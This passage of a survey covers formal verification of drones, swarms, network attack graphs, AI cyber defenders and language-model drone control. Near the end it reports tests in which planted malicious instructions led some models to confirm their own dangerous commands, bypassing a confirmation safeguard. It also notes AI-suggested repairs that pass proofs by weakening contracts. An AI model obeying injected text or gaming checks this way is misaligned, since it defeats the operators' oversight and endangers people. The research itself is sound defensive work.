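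### Software modules on one aircraft

Modules within a single aircraft can also interfere with each other. ICAROUS is a NASA prototype that lets engineers assemble an unmanned aircraft's software from separate modules for jobs such as monitoring traffic and following a flight plan. The Cognition module makes the decisions. It has a handler for each phase of the flight, and each handler has a priority and a trigger, which is a true-or-false condition. If several triggers are true, the handler with the highest priority runs.

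Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, began with a known fault. The handler that should engage the flight plan after take-off did not start, so the developers had added code to start it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz wrote a SPIN model of Cognition, the Guidance module that follows the plan, and the simulation software that runs them both. They left out positions and let the aircraft take between one and three time steps to reach each waypoint. They found three errors, one after another:

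| Behaviour | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| After take-off, the modules kept running but no trigger ever became true | The flight-plan handler was waiting for the mission phase to change to "flight", and nothing changed it | The take-off handler changes the phase when it finishes |
| The aircraft set the same flight plan repeatedly | The trigger stayed true, so the handler restarted each time it finished | The handler sets the plan once, records that it has done so, and stays active |
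| The flight-plan handler never ran its closing steps | When the landing handler took over, Cognition simply marked the interrupted handler as done | Cognition runs the closing steps first |

The second repair exposed the third error, which was that the handler skipped its closing steps when it was interrupted. Before that repair, the handler kept restarting and ran those steps every time, which hid the error.

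For the second error, they used the property

`F (count = 1) ∧ G (count ≤ 1)`

where `count` is the number of times the aircraft has set its flight plan. Both halves are necessary, since an aircraft that never set a plan would satisfy the second half.

An experimental version of the code with the repairs passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The test that failed involves the Traffic Monitor, a module that is not in the model. The repairs therefore work for the modules in the model but may be incomplete for the whole aircraft.

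SPIN proved that the aircraft reaches waypoint 4 before waypoint 5, but could not finish checking a longer formula that covered all the waypoints. In the worst case, checking time grows exponentially with the number of temporal operators. An engineer could instead check each pair of consecutive waypoints separately, with formulas such as `(¬waypoint3) U waypoint2`, which together establish the whole order.

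The study is good evidence that model checking can analyze modules that switch each other on and off, but it barely tests concurrency. The simulation software calls the modules one at a time, so the model branches only on how long the aircraft takes to reach each waypoint and to land. In the version of ICAROUS meant for real aircraft, the modules run in parallel, and the order of their messages occasionally makes a test fail. Humphrey and Muñoz plan to model that version next.

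### From a central planner to drones that decide for themselves

If one central program assigns the cells in a search, two drones cannot claim the same cell. Checking can then focus on that program and on what the drones do if they lose contact with it. A decentralised team can keep working without a central planner, but its members may disagree about the situation, and the model has to include every way they can disagree.

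A patrol protocol from 2008 shows how hard such teams are to reason about, even when each drone follows simple rules. Several drones fly back and forth along a line at the same speed and can exchange information only when they meet. Each is supposed to end up patrolling an equal share of the line. A drone calculates its share from its estimates of where the line ends and how many drones are on either side. When two drones meet, they combine their estimates, fly together to the estimated boundary between their shares, and separate. A drone that reaches an end of the line corrects its estimate and turns round.

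T is the time one drone needs to fly the whole line. The designers argued that all the estimates would be correct within 3T, and that the drones would settle into their shares within another 2T. Greve, Davis and Humphrey (2022), in *A Mechanized Proof of Bounded Convergence Time*, recall that this work had been simulated extensively and cited close to 200 times when Davis and Humphrey checked it with AGREE. The checker found counterexamples in which three drones took as long as 3.5T to correct their estimates. Avigad and van Doorn (2020), in *Progress on a perimeter surveillance problem*, later showed that three drones can take almost 3⅔T, and very large teams almost 4T. The original argument had relied on a mistaken intuition about which starting positions were worst.

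AGREE also confirmed that drones with correct estimates settle within 2T, but only for teams of up to six. The check for six drones took about 20 days on 40 processor cores. Avigad and van Doorn then proved by hand that n drones with correct estimates settle within (2 − 1/n)T, for any n, and Greve and colleagues checked the proof with the theorem prover ACL2. For four drones at 20 metres per second on a 12-kilometre line, T is 10 minutes, so they settle within 17.5 minutes.

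The theorem assumes that the line and the team do not change, and that all drones fly at the same speed and turn instantly. Avigad and van Doorn left open how long a team of any size needs to correct its estimates. Model checking was well suited to finding the mistake because one small team was enough to refute the claim.

### The operator as part of the model

Operators act at the same time as their vehicles, and their performance changes during a mission. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a drone that photographs six places on a road network. The drone flies itself, while the operator aims the camera, decides whether each picture is good enough, and chooses the next road at three of the six places. If a picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. Each retry takes 10 units of time,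 and each stretch of road takes 60.

The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In a typical version of the model, the operator takes a good picture with probability 0.9 if the workload is low and 0.8 if it is high. The model counts the pictures the operator has taken and, when the count reaches a threshold such as 10, multiplies both probabilities by a fatigue factor such as 0.7. PRISM combines this operator model with a 63-state drone model, which gives about 60,000 states, and finds the route with the lowest expected time.

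With these numbers, a fresh operator succeeds on 85% of attempts and needs 1.18 attempts per place on average, so the extra circling adds about 1.8 units of time. A tired operator succeeds on 59.5% and needs 1.68 attempts, which adds 6.8 units. Fatigue adds about 5 units per place, a twelfth of the time needed to fly one stretch of road. This helps explain why Feng and colleagues found that the operator's choice of roads affected the mission much more than fatigue did.

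They also calculated the trade-off between speed and risk. For a mission to three of the places, the fastest plan takes about 400 units of time and enters a restricted zone 0.75 times on average. A plan that never enters one takes at least 1,040 units. A commander can choose either of these plans or one in between.

If nobody knows how an operator chooses roads, the engineer can model the mission as a game in which the drone's plan must work against every choice the operator might make. The operator could then send the drone in a circle forever, so Feng and colleagues assumed that, with a fixed probability, the operator lets the drone choose. They found that the worst-case mission gets shorter as this probability rises. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions, because the game assumes the operator makes the least helpful choices and leaves out any benefit from the operator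 noticing something that the drone has missed.

The operator's numbers are all fictional, though they follow general trends in research on human performance. The study therefore shows how to include workload and fatigue in a model, but does not measure their effects. Feng and colleagues left response time to future work. An engineer could represent it with a timer that starts when the drone requests a decision. Suppose that four drones send requests to one operator at the same moment, and each decision takes 20 seconds. The last drone waits 80 seconds and, at 20 metres per second, flies 1.6 kilometres before it gets an answer. The delay also depends on how many people share the work. In *Modeling Human Workload in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Moore, Ivie and colleagues model how workload is distributed among several operators and automated components, with the eventual aim of needing fewer people.

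### Methods for larger teams

The 2026 survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* still describes safety guarantees for whole swarms as an open challenge. Several methods make teams easier to check, and each relies on an assumption about the team.

**Contracts.** As in the air-taxi study, an engineer can check each team member against its own contract. In the search mission, a drone might guarantee that it never enters a cell that another drone has claimed, assuming it hears of every claim before it chooses a cell. Six checks of ten states each then replace one check of a million states. The reasoning across contracts must not be circular, so engineers commonly let each vehicle's guarantee at one step depend only on what the others did at earlier steps.

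**Symmetry.** If six vehicles are identical, it doesn't matter which of them is taxiing and which is cruising. The checker only has to count the vehicles in each state, which reduces the million joint states to 5,005. The reduction is smaller if the vehicles differ. Three radar drones and three camera drones have 48,400 joint states, and if each of the six has its own rank, there is no reduction. Even with symmetry reduction, the number of states still grows as vehicles are added. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reports that the number of robots limited the checks more than the size of the area did. With an encoding based on relative positions, a full check of only four robots took too long.

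Some proofs that a property holds for any number of vehicles use a cutoff, a team size for which a successful check guarantees the property for all larger teams. Others replace exact counts with rough ones. For example, a model that records only whether no vehicle, one vehicle or more than one is in each of ten states has at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, however large the team. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) uses cutoffs for properties about what agents know as well as what they do. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses logical formulas about teams of unspecified size directly, without cutoffs or rough counts.

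These methods need identical programs, restricted ways of interacting, and a proof that the cutoff is valid. Checking a few small teams and finding no error is not such a proof. In the patrol protocol, for example, three drones can meet at the same point, a case that the original description does not cover and that a check of two drones could never reveal.

**Learning the plan.** The tools above check an existing plan, but a model checker can also search for one. *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) compares an exhaustive search for mission plans with a method that uses machine learning. The exhaustive search finds a correct plan whenever one exists, but cannot handle many vehicles. The learning method can handle more vehicles, and any plan it returns is correct, but it may miss a plan that exists.

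**Checking in flight.** Drones can check the next few seconds as they fly, instead of examining every possible mission beforehand. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of this with eight drones. Each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts the box to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones act to avoid a collision.

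A check took about half a second, and broadcasting took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of that, so a faster processor would help very little. The drones never collided in 140 individual flights, including six with all eight drones together. This evidence is unusually realistic, since Phillips and colleagues found that only 8% of 330 swarm papers included any outdoor experiments, and only 1% flew more than three drones outdoors.

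### What jamming and deception do to the assumptions

An enemy does not have to defeat the proof if it can make one of its assumptions false:

| Method | What it relies on | What an enemy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Each vehicle receives the messages that its contract mentions | Block a claim, so that two drones enter the same cell |
| Symmetry | All vehicles behave alike | Jam one vehicle, which then behaves differently |
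| Results for any number | Every member runs the same program | Add an impostor or take over a member |
| Checks in flight | Recent messages, and positions within the stated GPS error | Block the messages, or shift a position by more than that error |

Adding states to the model can restore some of these assumptions. If any vehicle may be jammed, the engineer can add a jammed version of each vehicle's ten states. The six vehicles are then interchangeable again, but the number of combinations rises from 5,005 to 177,100.

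Lost messages require a change to the drones' rules as well as to the model. For example, a drone could enter a cell only after every teammate has acknowledged its claim, and refuse to acknowledge any claim that competes with its own. Two drones would then never enter the same cell, whichever messages the enemy blocked. However, a jammer could stop the whole search by blocking one drone's messages. Alternatively, each drone could be given its own sector before take-off and withdraw there if it loses contact. The withdrawal needs no messages, as long as the drones can reach their sectors without crossing each other's paths.

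False messages are harder to deal with than missing ones. Digital signatures can stop an outsider from forging a message, but a drone with a spoofed GPS receiver will still sign a false position. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) have the operator independently confirm the drone's reported location from time to time. They model the mission as a game against an attacker who feeds the drone false data while trying to avoid detection, and they ran experiments to learn how people carry out the location checks. Every check adds to the operator's workload, so an engineer who relies on this defence also has to model fatigue and delay.

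In *Designing the Control of a UAV Fleet with Model Checking*, Bohn, Sivilotti and Weide treat a search for moving targets as a game between pursuers and evaders. The drones are faster than the targets, but a drone can detect a target only when both are in the same place. The engineer has the checker test the claim that no search is guaranteed to find the target. If the claim is false, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a search plan that works against every move the model allows the target to make.

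A team can also break a rule that every member obeys. In a simulated reconnaissance mission by Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, the team must not assemble a complete intelligence profile of a certain site without approval. An attacker plants a message that leads four vehicles to collect one part each: coordinates, images, details of communications equipment and access routes. Each vehicle is allowed to collect its part, so a check of each vehicle against its own rules finds nothing wrong. The forbidden condition appears only in a property of the whole team:

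`G (¬approved → ¬(coordinates ∧ images ∧ communications ∧ routes))`

Here each name means that some vehicle has collected that part. To check the property during a mission, a monitor needs reports from all four vehicles, and the attacker may jam one of them. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have the monitor report "unknown" when evidence is missing. If the monitor treated a missing report as compliance, the attacker could hide a violation by jamming a vehicle.

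## Checking agents that act in computer networks

Break-ins to computer networks often resemble the reconnaissance example, in which four permitted actions combined into one forbidden result. Even if no single machine has a serious weakness, attackers who exploit several minor ones in the right order can reach their target. Scanners that examine one machine at a time miss such combinations. Red teams, who test a network by attacking it with permission, may miss them too. Jha (2008) notes in *Model Checking and Security* that red teams cannot guarantee they have explored every possibility.

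### From a network to a model

Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, treat a successful attack as a violation of a safety property, so a model checker's counterexample is an attack. Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004) reprints work from 2002 by Sheyner, Jha, Wing and colleagues that describes the model in detail. A state records four kinds of fact:

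- the services that each host (a computer on the network) runs, and their known flaws
- which hosts can connect to which others, and for which service, so a firewall appears as a missing connection
- which hosts accept logins from which others without a password
- the attacker's privilege on each host, which is none, user or administrator.

Each possible attack step has preconditions and effects. For example, to log in from one host to another without a password, the attacker needs user privilege on the first host, a connection, and a second host that trusts the first. The effect is user privilege on the second host. The checker may choose any step whose preconditions hold, from any host to any other. To protect a server that holds records, the property is

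`AG (privilege(records) < administrator)`

An ordinary model checker stops at the first violation, so a network's owner who repairs that weakness may find another attack on the next run. Sheyner's group modified the model checker NuSMV to return all the attacks at once, as an attack graph. The modified checker finds every state the attacker can reach, then works backwards from the bad states to find which of these can lead to one. It keeps only those states and the steps between them. The group proved that the graph contains every attack the model allows and no state that isn't part of one. Red teams had previously drawn such graphs by hand, which the group considered impractical beyond about a hundred nodes.

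### Three hosts and five steps

Suppose that a small network has a web server, a staff workstation and a records server. The attacker starts outside, and five steps are possible:

| Step | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Access to the web server |
| B | Nothing | Access to the workstation |
| C | Access to the web server | User privilege on the records server |
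| D | Access to the workstation | User privilege on the records server |
| E | User privilege on the records server | Administrator privilege on the records server |

The attacker either has or lacks access to each of the web server and the workstation, and has one of three privileges on the records server. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, of which the attacker can reach ten. In the other two, the attacker has access to the records server but to neither of the other machines.

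If the attacker never takes a step that gains nothing new, the graph contains eight attacks. The shortest are A-C-E and B-D-E. In the other six, such as A-B-C-E, the attacker breaks into both outer machines along the way. The owner can now compare defences:

| Defence | Attacks left |
|---|---|
| Repair the web server (removes A) | 1 |
| Repair the workstation (removes B) | 1 |
| Refuse logins from the web server (removes C) | 4 |
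| Refuse logins from the workstation (removes D) | 4 |
| Repair the records server (removes E) | 0 |

Only the repair to the records server blocks every attack path. Repairing the web server removes seven of the eight attacks but leaves one that the attacker can still use.

If nobody can repair the records server, perhaps because its manufacturer has closed, the owner needs one defence that removes A or C and another that removes B or D. Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy here, but 30 possible defences have more than a billion combinations. Sheyner and Wing show in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They use standard algorithms that find approximate answers.

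The number of states is also a problem. Twenty hosts with three possible privilege levels each can be in about 3.5 billion states. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) avoids this problem by assuming that an attacker never needs to backtrack and so keeps every privilege gained. The order of the steps then no longer matters, and the effort grows polynomially with the size of the network instead of exponentially.

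Sheyner's group also modelled an intrusion detection system, which raises an alarm when it recognises an attack. Some steps trigger the alarm, some don't, and some have a version of each kind. The property becomes

`AG (privilege(records) < administrator ∨ alarm)`

The graph now contains only undetected attacks. In the group's example, the system monitored traffic from outside but not between the two hosts inside, and the graph can show where another sensor would help most. However, the property also holds if the alarm sounds just as the attacker takes over the server, because it doesn't require anyone to respond in time.

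### Adding a defender that responds

A defence agent adds its own steps to the model. It might cut a connection or restore a host from a clean copy, which removes the attacker's privileges on that host. The checker has to try every move by the attacker against the agent's responses.

In the three-host network, suppose that E is still possible and that the agent sees every step and can restore one host after each. When the attacker takes A, the agent restores the web server, so the attacker is outside the network again and the records server is safe.

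Suppose that the attacker can take two steps before each response, and begins with A and C. If the agent restores the records server, the attacker repeats C and then takes E. If the agent restores the web server, the attacker is still on the records server and takes E immediately. The agent loses either way, so whether the property holds depends on how fast the agent responds. Restoring the web server also leaves the attacker with access to only the records server, which was impossible without a defender. The simplifying assumption that attackers keep every privilege no longer holds exactly, because the agent can take privileges away.

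The faster agent has a different problem, because the attacker can repeat A forever. The agent then restores the web server forever, and customers may never get to use it. A checker needs a second property that covers customers' access to the service, as it did for the defender that blocked addresses in Jones and colleagues' training exercise.

The agent also needs administrator privilege on every host it restores. An attacker who took over the agent's machine would have that privilege too and could reach the records without E. The model should therefore include the agent's machine as a fourth host, and repairing the records server may then no longer break every path.

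### What researchers have verified about learned defenders

Many recent defence agents choose actions with a policy, usually a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated computer network. Very few published studies verify such agents, and those that do restrict the agent or simplify its environment.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the agent to transitions allowed by a learned graph of causes and effects. This gives the checker an explicit set of states with no loops within each phase of an investigation. Temporal logic can express rules about what the agent does when its uncertainty is high, and a probabilistic version can bound how often something happens. According to the paper, the guarantees depend on the learned graph being correct and are not an exhaustive verification of the real environment.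 If the graph lacks a link between two machines, the checker will not explore attacks that use that link.

An earlier paper, *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021), puts a constraint solver inside the agent's decision loop. The solver checks each decision against safety and security requirements as the agent makes it, and the results also steer the agent's learning. In a simulated physical system, the agent defeated varied attack strategies in 99% of cases. The solver's guarantee covers only the listed requirements, not this success rate.

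Researchers have methods for checking a neural network's choices directly, but have mostly tried them on problems other than computer networks. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method for policies that choose between actions at random. The method groups similar states into regions and calculates bounds on the probabilities within each region for a probabilistic model checker to use. It worked on several standard reinforcement-learning problems. It is harder to apply to a computer network, where one changed connection can matter a great deal and it is therefore less clear which states are similar.

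#### What the simulation contests measure

Without proofs, most of the evidence comes from simulated contests. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes the CAGE challenges, which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US support through a joint research programme. In one challenge, five agents defend separate segments of a network.

*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used an extended version of the second challenge, with three or four subnetworks of two to five hosts each. The defender starts at zero and can only lose points:

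| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| The attacker gains administrator privilege on a host | −0.1 |
| The defender restores a machine | −1 |
| The attacker disrupts a critical server | −10 |

These weights reflect a judgement that ten restored machines are as bad as one disrupted critical server. The average score can also hide whether the harm was minor or severe. An average of −1 per run could mean that the defender restores one machine every time, or that the attacker disrupts a critical server in one run out of ten. The study sensibly counts the disruptions separately, over 100 runs. Even if a defender had none in 100 runs, its true disruption rate could be as high as 3%, and this limit would apply only to the attacker it faced.

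*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG, the simulator behind these challenges, also lacks some of the actions available to human defenders. A high score is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn the contest, but much weaker evidence that it would protect a real network. Model checking could complement the contests, for example by searching for any state in which the trained policy restores a healthy critical server, but the network would have to be small or heavily abstracted.

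### The aircraft as a target

An unmanned aircraft is also a small computer network, and an attacker who enters it can bypass the mission agent. In 2013 a red team working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, took over the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team could have crashed the aircraft or diverted it anywhere. The attack was the starting point for HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme to build vehicle software that resists such attacks. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the cost of the aircraft part of the programme at $18 million over four and a half years.

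The helicopter has a mission computer, which talks to the ground and runs the camera, and a flight computer, which flies the aircraft. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe how they rebuilt much of the software on both. The strength of the evidence varied from part to part:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rules for which ground station may control what | Model checking with AGREE, using contracts |
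| seL4, the core of the mission computer's operating system | Machine-checked proof that the code matches its specification and keeps programs apart |
| Rewritten communication and mission-management code | A programming language that prevents memory errors, but no proof that the code does its job |
| The flight computer's operating system | No proof, but the mission computer shields it from outside contact |
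| The camera software | None, since the design assumes it may be hostile |

Several ground stations can send commands to one aircraft, and each has permission for certain actions, such as moving the camera or changing the route. Cofer and colleagues used model checking in AGREE to verify that the aircraft never acts on a command from a station without the necessary permission. This result is useful only if an attacker in the camera software cannot write directly into the memory of the program that enforces the rule. The seL4 proof guarantees this by showing that the kernel lets programs exchange data only through the channels that its configuration allows.

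DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to break into the modified helicopter and failed, even with all the design documents, models, source code and analysis results. The team then received access to the camera's partition, a sealed-off section of the mission computer, and could not get out of it. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under attack from hostile camera software and an infected USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

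This is unusually strong evidence because the attackers knew far more than an enemy would, and the original software had lasted less than an hour against them. But DARPA's statement that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the partition is slightly too strong. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the security of the whole system was informal, and that the proofs did not cover information leaked through timing.

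Cofer and colleagues also excluded two attacks from the start. Nobody can stop an enemy from jamming the radio, so they required only that the aircraft follow a set procedure when the link fails. They treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, so an attacker with a stolen identity could crash the aircraft.

The proofs also did not cover whether the helicopter makes good decisions. An attacker who controls the camera can still send false data to the mission-management program. The program checks the data, but false data that looks plausible could pass and give the agent a false belief, as a spoofed GPS signal can.

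### From specialists to ordinary engineers

DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving trucks. A newer programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary product engineers produce and maintain verified software. *Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) lists obstacles to this, including tools designed for specialists, languages that few engineers know and counterexamples that are hard to understand.

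They address the last of these with AGREE-Dog, an assistant built on language models. It reads the design, the requirements and a counterexample from AGREE, explains the failure in English and suggests a repair. If the engineer accepts the suggestion, AGREE checks the whole design again. They planted faults in a model of a self-driving car in 13 scenarios and report that every repaired design passed. Repairs that used to take days or weeks took minutes or less.

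The second check catches a repair that doesn't work, but a repair can also pass by weakening the contract. If a contract fails when a sensor gives a wrong reading, adding the assumption that the sensor is always right lets the proof succeed. Tahat and colleagues found that some suggested repairs violated the system's requirements, and they have the assistant check its suggestions against a predefined list. An engineer should still read every change to an assumption or guarantee.

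### The falling cost of proofs

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines. Few projects could commit that much labor. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

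Fuzz tests feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 existing fuzz tests, Claude proved that the compiled program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the result is about 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof. No one will read it all, and no one has to, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still need to read the statement that the model proved.

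That statement is weaker for the libraries than for seL4, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that programs don't crash. A library that never crashes could still accept a forged command. Claude's proofs also assume a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and cover only the code that the tests reach. The figure of 20 person-years is therefore not for an equivalent result, though the effort required has clearly fallen by a very large amount.

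Memory errors are still worth eliminating from an aircraft, because they were among the flaws that let the red team into the original helicopter, through software Boeing had obtained from others. Proofs for other processors are also appearing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in the helicopter's original mission computer. AI models produced the proof with guidance from specialists. It applies to the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

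### Unknown flaws and changing networks

An attack graph, like any model with a fixed list of attacker moves, leaves out flaws that nobody has reported. If the records server in the three-host example has a second, unreported flaw, the attacker can still take A and C and then exploit that flaw, even after the owner has removed E.

To account for undiscovered flaws, an engineer can give the attacker in the model a fixed number of extra steps, each of which grants administrator privilege on any host the attacker can connect to. If only the records server is repaired, the attacker needs one such step to overcome the defence. If all three machines are repaired and the records server has no direct connection from outside, the attacker needs two, one to enter an outer machine and another to take over the records server. The number of extra steps needed doesn't measure how likely an attack is, but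 it shows which networks depend on a single machine having no undiscovered flaws.

HACMS took this idea further by giving the red team full control of the camera's partition. That control represented every flaw the camera software might contain, so the isolation proof doesn't require a list of them. The proof still depends on the kernel, hardware and configuration matching their models, and an unknown flaw in the processor could invalidate it.

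The other limit is that networks change after the check. If someone connects the records server directly to the internet for an afternoon of maintenance, an attacker may need only one unknown flaw instead of two. The owner of a small network can quickly generate a new attack graph, but only after learning of the change. Proofs about code have taken longer to update. One change that affected less than 5% of seL4's code took about a person-year to prove again, because many earlier results depended on what it altered. Cheaper AI-written proofs should help most with this kind of repeated work.

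A defence agent also changes the network whenever it cuts a connection or moves a service to another machine. Before it acts, it can run the checker on a copy of the model and reject any change that opens a new path. In the three-host network, this would stop the agent from letting outsiders connect directly to the records server while the web server is being restored. But the copy has to match the real network at that moment. If a technician has plugged in a laptop that the agent hasn't detected, the checker may approve a change that gives an attacker a path through the laptop.

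## Guarding learned components and language models in operation

Some drones now use onboard neural networks to interpret camera images, and some take flight commands from language models that translate plain-English requests. Both kinds of model get their behaviour from training, and a model checker can rarely search that behaviour completely. Engineers therefore look for ways to limit the harm caused by a learned component's mistakes.

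### Why the search does not finish

The Gwendolen agent that kept an old fuel reading had 365 reachable states. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, according to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). Each image consists of 216,000 values, and with the usual 256 levels for each value, the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits. Abstraction helped with the Gwendolen agent because an engineer could see that it did not use exact distances, but nobody can see in advance which pixels a network does not use.

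Some tools check networks by handling whole ranges of inputs at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest between 13 of them. In a typical task, the tool is given an image and must determine, within a time limit, whether changing each pixel by up to a small set amount can alter the network's answer. Many tools do not account for rounding in the network's calculations, so the organisers run each counterexample through the network before accepting it. The paper still calls neural network verification "an open problem", and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that such methods do not scale to large, deep networks.

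Even with faster tools, nobody would know how to write the property. `G (carInImage → carReported)` can be checked only if someone defines which of the possible images make `carInImage` true. In practice, the training examples take the place of a specification, and they are always incomplete.

Language models are even harder to verify. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, point out that these models have billions of parameters, that their answers vary from run to run, and that no formal specification defines a correct answer to a plain-language request. By contrast, when a Soar agent learns, it adds rules that a translator can process.

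### Replacing a camera network with its error rates

If the network is too large to include in the model, an engineer can replace it with a record of how often it is wrong. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for TaxiNet. It divides the taxiway into five bands and the aircraft's heading into three ranges, which gives 15 states. A sixteenth, the error state, covers any aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

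For each true state, they counted TaxiNet's answers on images taken in that state. In bright light, when the aircraft was centred and straight, the network got it right 964 times and wrongly reported a turn to one particular side 44 times. In the dark, it was right 499 times and reported that same turn 621 times. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives a probability, and the model then needs only one rule for moving from state s to state s′:

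`P(s → s′) = sum of P(answer y | s) over all y that steer the aircraft from s to s′`

The result is a Markov chain with 16 states, however large the network is. Watson and colleagues used PRISM to analyse 20 time steps in each kind of light and then combined the results into runs of 40 steps:

| Lighting | Probability of reaching the error state |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
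| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

An engineer who pooled the images would report a risk ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

These figures are for the worst starting conditions in which the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%. The other 10% may be assigned to any starting state. When the aircraft most probably starts at the far right, the bright-light risk is 21.5%, so at least one starting state must be that dangerous. A tenth of 21.5% is 2.15%, which is most of the 3.0% bright-light risk. An aircraft that starts centred and straight therefore fails at most about 1% of the time in bright light. The same calculation gives a little over 50% in the dark, so the risk there comes from the network rather than the starting position.

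Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when the light changes in an unknown order. From suitable starting conditions, the probability of an error within k periods of 20 steps is at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ. After five periods the bound is 84%, which is valid but too high to be very useful.

The method assumes that the network's output depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's current state. As with the intruder-scanning sensor, mistakes may come in runs, which the chain does not model. The states are also coarse. The central band is 3.2 metres wide, and the network may do worse near its edges. Watson and colleagues advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt". The contrast between light and dark is much more convincing than any single figure.

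Fog would require new images and a new table of error rates. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how far an old model can be trusted in a new place. They give each error rate a range instead of a single value, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of safety that the ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the rates there lie within the ranges. For example, an engineer might conclude that there is a 90% chance that the model fits the new airport, and that if it does, at least 95% of runs are safe. Wider ranges raise the chance that the model fits but lower the share of runs guaranteed to be safe. The group tested the method on a synthetic task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, but not yet with a real camera in fog.

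A more cautious method does not use error rates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and derives the assumptions about them under which the aircraft stays safe. However, the method does not measure the risk when the network breaks an assumption.

All of this is hard to apply to a language model, because a table of errors needs a short list of correct answers, and there is no such list for a request like "check whether the north fence is damaged".

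### Checked code between a language model and a drone

Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model as an untrusted source of commands. The model can call 98 functions on their server, such as taking off or flying to a point. The server runs fixed checks on every call, including limits on altitude and speed and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. Ordinary code performs these checks, and the model cannot alter them.

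In the main experiment, eleven models flew eight missions five times each on two simulated autopilots. Smaller experiments brought the total to 1,037 scored trials, including 27 on real quadcopters inside netted cages. The researchers judged each flight from its records, not the model's account. Some missions tested safety by setting a destination outside the fence or planting malicious instructions in text that the model read.

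| Safeguard | Can the model complete it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | No | In 110 trials, the models declined to go 48 times and the server refused the command in the other 62 |
| Altitude limit | No | The server refused every excessive climb |
| Confirmation of dangerous commands | Yes | It stopped invented confirmations, but some manipulated models confirmed their own commands |
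| Safety pilot's radio switch | No | It worked on both of the real aircraft on which the team tried it |

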